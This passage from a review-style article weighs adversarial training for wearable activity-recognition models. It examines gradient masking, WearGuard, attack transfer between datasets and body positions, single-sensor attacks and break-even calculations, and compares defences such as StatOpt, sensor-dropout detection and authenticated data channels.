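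BEAT's results look much better, but gradient masking may explain part of them. SMART's success rate against SGN fell from 96.4% with one added network to 40.1% with five and 27.4% with seven. Wang and colleagues show that the average gradient shrinks towards zero as they add networks, and treat this as a source of robustness. But vanishing gradients are also a common cause of gradient masking.

They tested for this problem in two ways. An adaptive attack that averaged gradients over several altered inputs did at most 3.5 points better than SMART, but averaging doesn't help much if all the gradients are close to zero. They also ran BASAR, which uses no gradients and looks for a small change that alters the label. For SGN on NTU60, the average change BASAR needed rose only from 0.06 to 0.08, whereas SMART's success rate fell by 60 points.

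The small loss of clean accuracy is well supported, since it appears across 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The size of the robustness gain is much less certain. Running AutoAttack's ratio-loss attack and its gradient-free search at a fixed budget would be a good way to measure it.

### Repairing the signal with WearGuard

*WearGuard* is the most relevant recent defence because it uses inertial data. Its first part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a window into fewer numbers and rebuilds the signal from them. It is trained with several "teacher" networks to reconstruct clean windows from corrupted ones. The second part trains the activity model's internal features to stay consistent over time and to preserve the relationships between activities.

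The paper reports recovering over 85% of clean accuracy under four major attacks. This figure measures accuracy under attack, so it does not show how much accuracy the defended system loses on unaltered windows. If the ordinary model had 95% clean accuracy, the defended system could have 94% or 84%, and the reported recovery would be the same.

Reconstruction could well lower clean accuracy, because an autoencoder has to discard some detail, which may include the difference between climbing and descending stairs. On Wi-Fi data, *SecureSense* found that an earlier reconstruction defence, Defense-GAN, matched the ordinary model's clean accuracy of 96.6%, but that result may not carry over to a small autoencoder on inertial signals.

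It is also unclear from WearGuard's abstract whether the attackers knew about the reconstruction step. Suppose the step averages each reading with the next one. An attack that alternately adds and subtracts 0.1 would disappear. An attacker who knew about the averaging would instead add 0.1 to a long run of readings, and that change would pass through intact. A learned autoencoder is more complicated, but an attacker who has its weights can run PGD through the autoencoder and the classifier together.

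If the four attacks targeted only the classifier, the 85% figure measures protection against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. An attack on the whole system could do far more damage. To compare WearGuard with adversarial training, researchers would need to run that attack on both at the same budget. They would also need to measure WearGuard's clean accuracy by passing the unaltered test windows through its autoencoder.

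## When is the exchange worth making in a wearable device?

Adversarial training is worth the loss in clean accuracy only if someone is likely to attack the device in a way that the training can resist. A step counter that nobody attacks would lose accuracy without any benefit.

### Who would attack, and what could they change?

The wearer has the easiest access to the device. Someone whose insurer gives discounts for exercise may want an inactive afternoon to count as walking, but that person can give the phone to a friend who is going for a walk. The signal is then a real recording of walking, so adversarial training can't help.

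Malicious software on a phone or watch, or someone who intercepts the data on its way to a server, could alter the sensor readings before they reach the classifier. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, suggest that criminals could degrade a health service and in effect hold its users hostage. An attacker might also make the classifier label a fall as sitting, so that no help comes.

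An attacker with full control of a wearable's readings could replace those from a fall with an old recording of sitting. Adversarial training is therefore useful only when something limits the attacker. For example, the system might reject implausible signals, or the attacker might control only one of several sensors.

An attacker who alters live readings also has limited time, and must choose the changes before the window is complete. Belkhouja therefore tested universal patterns, which apply the same change to every window. On WISDM, patterns that caused a 90% error rate on the attacker's copy of the model caused 75% on the target, and patterns that caused 70% on the copy caused 45% on the target. In tests on two other wearable datasets and two indoor-sensor datasets, FGSM attacks confined to 30% of the channels raised the error rate by up to 20%.

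A physical attacker would have to disturb the sensor itself, perhaps with vibration or electromagnetic interference. The survey *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* found no hardware tests of such attacks on wearable inertial sensors, although it notes that ultrasound can affect these sensors. *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023) cites demonstrations that modified software or hardware can falsify sensor data. This is consistent with the survey's finding, because falsifying a reading is easier than physically producing the precise change that fools a classifier.

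The survey covers work up to December 2025, so it can't rule out a later demonstration. The gap also matters less for malicious software, which can change the sensor readings directly, as most experiments assume an attacker can.

### How far attacks carry over

*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) tests how well attacks built on one system work against another. This early version of their transfer study uses UCI-HAR, MHEALTH and recordings of seven people's daily lives.

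Attacks transferred best between models trained on the same data. With features scaled from −1 to 1 and an ε of 0.5, examples built with the basic iterative method against a dense network on UCI-HAR fooled five other classifiers 84% to 90% of the time. When the attack targeted "sitting", the rate was 25% to 42%. On the daily-life recordings, the same attack produced "sitting" at most 6% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner attack always fooled the UCI-HAR source network but fooled the other classifiers only 7% to 44% of the time.

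Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees as more robust choices. But in their own results, adversarial examples built directly against the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it 86% of the time, which weakens the case for using it. The same examples fooled the other five classifiers 77% to 90% of the time.

To test transfer between people, they trained one network on half of the volunteers and another on the rest. Untargeted attacks transferred well on UCI-HAR and MHEALTH, but targeted attacks mostly failed. Some of the untargeted success may be ordinary error, because the paper's definition of success includes every wrong label, and on UCI-HAR the target network misclassified 38% of the other group's windows without any attack.

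The results for body position are even harder to interpret. Targeted attacks built on wrist data succeeded up to 80% of the time against a chest model, while attacks from chest to ankle and from ankle to wrist almost never succeeded. But the chest model classified only 24% of unaltered wrist windows correctly, and it may have labelled many of them "sitting" even without an attack. The experiment also sent altered wrist recordings to a model for chest data, whereas a real attacker would more likely alter the chest readings.

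Adversarial examples transferred poorly between datasets unless the changes were very large. At an ε of 0.1, examples built on UCI-HAR fooled an MHEALTH model less than 0.2% of the time, and examples built on the daily-life data fooled a UCI-HAR model at most 25% of the time. At an ε of 0.9, nearly half the full range of the data, the highest rates were 40% and 83%, respectively.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label and has no similar data may therefore fail even against an ordinary model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest keeping the training data private for this reason. That helps less once a company has installed the model on thousands of watches, because an attacker who extracts it from one watch no longer needs to transfer attacks from a substitute model.

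### When only one sensor is compromised

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata tested an attacker who controls the ankle device, one of the three in MHEALTH. The attacker can read and change its data but has no access to the chest and wrist devices, so one network estimates their readings from the ankle data. A second network learns which changes to the ankle readings would make the full model output a chosen activity.

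The model had not trained on data from the two volunteers under attack. The 2026 survey reports a success rate of 50% to 100%, depending on the true activity and the one the attacker chose. The experiment assumes a strong attacker with accurate knowledge of the model. The ankle was also the most informative position, since a model using only that device had higher precision and recall than one using only the chest or wrist device.

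Extra sensors make the model more accurate but also give attackers more devices to break into. A model using only the chest device couldn't distinguish standing from sitting, and one using only the wrist device often missed walking. The full model could recognise every activity but relied on data from all three devices.

A developer who expects this kind of attack could train the model against changes to one device at a time. This might reduce clean accuracy less than training against changes to every channel, because the model would have fewer altered signals to learn.

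### A break-even calculation

On the most natural reading of *Adar*'s figures, the standard model scores 95.1% on clean data and 3.4% under attack, and the adversarially trained one scores 81.9% and 52.5%. If q is the share of windows under attack, their overall accuracies are

standard: 95.1 · (1 − q) + 3.4 · q

trained: 81.9 · (1 − q) + 52.5 · q

The trained model loses 13.2 points on clean windows and gains 49.1 on attacked ones. The two models are equally accurate when 13.2 · (1 − q) = 49.1 · q, so

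q = 13.2 / (13.2 + 49.1) ≈ 21%

A device that classifies a HAPT window every 1.28 seconds handles 67,500 windows a day. The adversarially trained model would be more accurate than the standard model only if attackers altered more than about 14,300 of those windows, equivalent to five hours of continuous attack every day. If they altered 1% of windows, the standard model would be 94.2% accurate and the adversarially trained model 81.6%.

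This calculation assumes that both models face the same attack, that attacks are equally likely during every activity and that all errors are equally costly. It also assumes that attackers don't give up when the defence makes them fail more often. The break-even point changes considerably with the size of the loss and the gain:

| Assumption | Clean points lost | Points gained under attack | Break-even share of attacked windows |
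|---|---|---|---|
| Most natural reading of *Adar* | 13.2 | 49.1 | 21% |
| Accuracy under attack rises only to 5.1% | 13.2 | 1.7 | 89% |
| Accuracy under attack rises to 80% | 13.2 | 76.6 | 15% |
| Better training method (invented) | 5 | 49.1 | 9% |
| Weak attack that the standard model mostly resists (invented) | 13.2 | 10 | 57% |

If adversarial training cost no clean accuracy, as for the large Wi-Fi networks, any attack at all would justify it.

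### When some errors matter more

Suppose an error on an attacked window is k times as harmful as one on a clean window. The break-even share becomes

q = 13.2 / (13.2 + 49.1 · k)

For a fall detector, k might be 100 if attackers hide falls while the extra clean errors only confuse walking with climbing stairs. The break-even share is then 0.27%, or about four minutes of attack a day.

But adversarial training may also make the detector miss more ordinary falls, which are just as dangerous as falls that an attacker hides. HAPT contains no falls, but suppose *Adar*'s percentages applied to them. If attackers tried to hide 10 of 1,000 falls, the standard model would detect 942 and the trained model 816, so adversarial training would leave 126 more people without help. If attackers tried to hide 300, the standard model would detect 676 and the trained model 731.

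The break-even share is again 21%, but here it is a share of falls. Giving missed falls more weight doesn't change it, because the weight applies equally to both models' errors. An attacker who waits for a fall could still exceed 21% while altering very few windows. An attack rate that high is unlikely across all users of a consumer watch, but plausible for one person whom someone wants to harm.

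If adversarial training made the detector mistake an additional 1% of windows for falls, it would add 675 wrong labels a day before any smoothing. According to the 2026 survey, frequent false alarms can lead carers to ignore real ones.

### Does worst-case training help with ordinary faults?

Adversarial training would be easier to justify if it also protected against faults that happen without an attacker. *In Shift and In Variance* (Khaked, Oishi and colleagues, 2025) describes the robustness of deep activity recognition models to real-world variation as untested. *Assessing the Impact of Sampling Irregularity in Time Series Data* (Liu, Geißler and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware limits, power saving and communication delays as causes of irregular readings. A sensor may also stop sending data, which can severely reduce accuracy (Hussein, Belkhouja and colleagues, *Energy-Efficient Missing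 Data Recovery in Wearable Devices*).

The usual perturbation budgets don't match these faults well. A tilt of only 6 degrees can change an acceleration axis by 0.1 g, and a tilt of 30 degrees can change it by 0.5 g. A budget large enough to cover the 30-degree tilt would also let an attacker make sitting look like standing. The same three angles are enough to describe a rotation's effect on every reading in the window, whereas an l-infinity budget allows a small, separate change to each reading.

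New wearers pose a similar problem because their movements may differ from the training data by far more than ε. No wearable study appears to have measured whether training against gradient attacks helps a model recognise their activities. Such training might make the model rely less on small habits of the training volunteers, but it might also make the model memorise their unusual sensor windows.

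### StatOpt: searching for sensor disturbances

*Reliable Machine Learning for Wearable Activity Monitoring* (Hussein, Belkhouja and colleagues, 2022) introduces StatOpt, which adapts the idea of adversarial training to ordinary faults. These include a sensor rotating or slipping from the knee to the ankle, and the sampling rate dropping to save energy.

The method in Belkhouja's dissertation starts with an ordinary classifier and a training window X, and picks a wrong label y′ at random. Like TSA-STAT, it then looks for a change p that makes the classifier output y′ while keeping certain statistics of the signal nearly the same. It adds X + p to the training data with the original label of X, then trains a new classifier on the original and altered windows. A developer who knows which sensors are likely to fail can restrict p to their channels.

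The statistics are each channel's skewness and kurtosis, and the body acceleration, which is √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) − 1 for an accelerometer that measures in g. Rotating the sensor doesn't change the body acceleration. A resting sensor might read (0.6, 0, 0.8) in one position and (0, 0, 1) in another, and both give 0. But some faults do change the statistics, since reversing an axis flips the sign of its skewness and scaling the readings changes the body acceleration. Belkhouja reports that all three statistics nevertheless stayed similar under real disturbances.

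Hussein and colleagues report that StatOpt improved accuracy by up to 50% under realistic conditions on two public activity datasets, with no extra work on the device. Typical improvements may be much smaller, and the figure doesn't show how StatOpt affects accuracy when the sensors work normally. Washington State University's *Researchers improve security for smart systems* adds that the method uses less energy than recalibrating the device.

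Unlike adversarial training, StatOpt builds its examples only once, against the original classifier. Its results are therefore evidence that searching for plausible disturbances can help with faults, but they don't show that the final model would resist a new attack.

### Sensors that lose synchronisation

*Broken time, stable models?* (Kostolani, Wolling and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to wearable activity recognition when sensors lose synchronisation. A clock that runs fast by 100 parts per million gains about a quarter of a millisecond in a 2.56-second window, but 0.36 seconds in an hour. If a second device's clock runs slow by the same amount, their signals are 0.72 seconds apart by then.

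Ordinary clock drift within a window is harmless, but the difference that accumulates between devices can lower accuracy. When someone walks, a footfall recorded by one device may line up with the middle of a step recorded by another. Readings can then change by nearly the full height of a peak, far more than a small ε covers. Regular synchronisation removes most of this error, so it is a better first remedy than training the model to tolerate misaligned data.

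### Costs and alternatives

Adversarial training adds no work on the device, but most alternatives either do or protect against fewer attacks.

*Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* looks for attacks by leaving sensors out. Its network classifies a window using all three MHEALTH devices, then again without each device in turn. If a label has a high probability with the ankle device but a low one without it, the program flags the ankle device. It can then ignore that device until someone checks it.

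At a suitable setting, the program missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6% of clean windows. It found the compromised device with an average recall of 92% and precision of 72%. If attackers altered one window in 1,000, about 60 of every 61 alarms would be false. But a false alarm only makes the system ignore one device for a while, which may do little harm if the other devices can still identify the activity.

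The paper argues that attackers can't avoid this check because they can't affect the result without their device. That holds only if the other devices can rule out the false label. If those devices can't tell sitting from standing, both labels may keep a high probability and the attack may go undetected.

Belkhouja proposes a related defence, DEED, which drops channels at random, classifies the window several times and compares the majority vote with the original answer. DEED needs no retraining, but it runs the network several extra times per window. It also keeps the most informative channels most often, and Belkhouja's attacks show that these are the best ones for an attacker to alter.

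A simpler form of redundancy gives each device its own classifier and takes a vote, so one compromised device can't outvote two others. But the model can no longer combine readings from different parts of the body, which may lower its clean accuracy.

Developers can also secure the data channel. The sensor computes a short code from its readings and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any data whose code doesn't match. This stops an interceptor from making small changes to the readings or replacing the whole window. It doesn't help if malicious software alters the data before the sensor computes the code, or if someone physically disturbs the sensor.

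| Defence | Extra training work | Extra work per window | Effect on clean data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | About 8 times the computation with 7 PGD steps | None | 13.2 points lost in *Adar* | Changes larger than the budget |
| StatOpt | A search for each training window, then retraining | None | Unclear | New attacks on the final model |
| Leaving out one device at a time | A specially trained network | Three more runs for three devices | Up to 6% false alarms | Activities that the other devices can't tell apart |
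| One vote per device | One classifier per device | One run per device | May lose accuracy | Most devices compromised |
| Authenticated data channel | None | A short calculation | None | Changes made before the calculation |

### Should adversarial training be the default?

Adversarial training is probably not worth the lost accuracy in an ordinary fitness tracker. Attacks would have to be very common for the added robustness to outweigh a loss like *Adar*'s, and the people with most reason to cheat have easier methods. Securing the data channel and training on realistic sensor faults should come first, since both address likely problems without requiring the model to resist every small change. The 2026 survey, however, calls adversarial training effective for general activity recognition.

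The case for adversarial training is stronger when one successful attack could do serious harm, or when many devices run the same model and one universal pattern could fool them all. Developers also can't know in advance how often attacks will happen. The loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable, since the survey describes a study of skeleton data in which training against changes to bone lengths alone improved both robustness and clean accuracy.

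A device could run the standard model by default and switch to the adversarially trained one when a detector raises an alarm. Suppose the detector catches 97% of attacks, has a 6% false alarm rate and works equally well on easy and difficult windows. With the accuracies reported in *Adar*, the combined system would score 94.3% on clean data and 51.0% under attack, and would be the better choice once attackers altered more than about 1.6% of windows. These figures come from different datasets and attacks, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool it too, so the real benefit could be much smaller.
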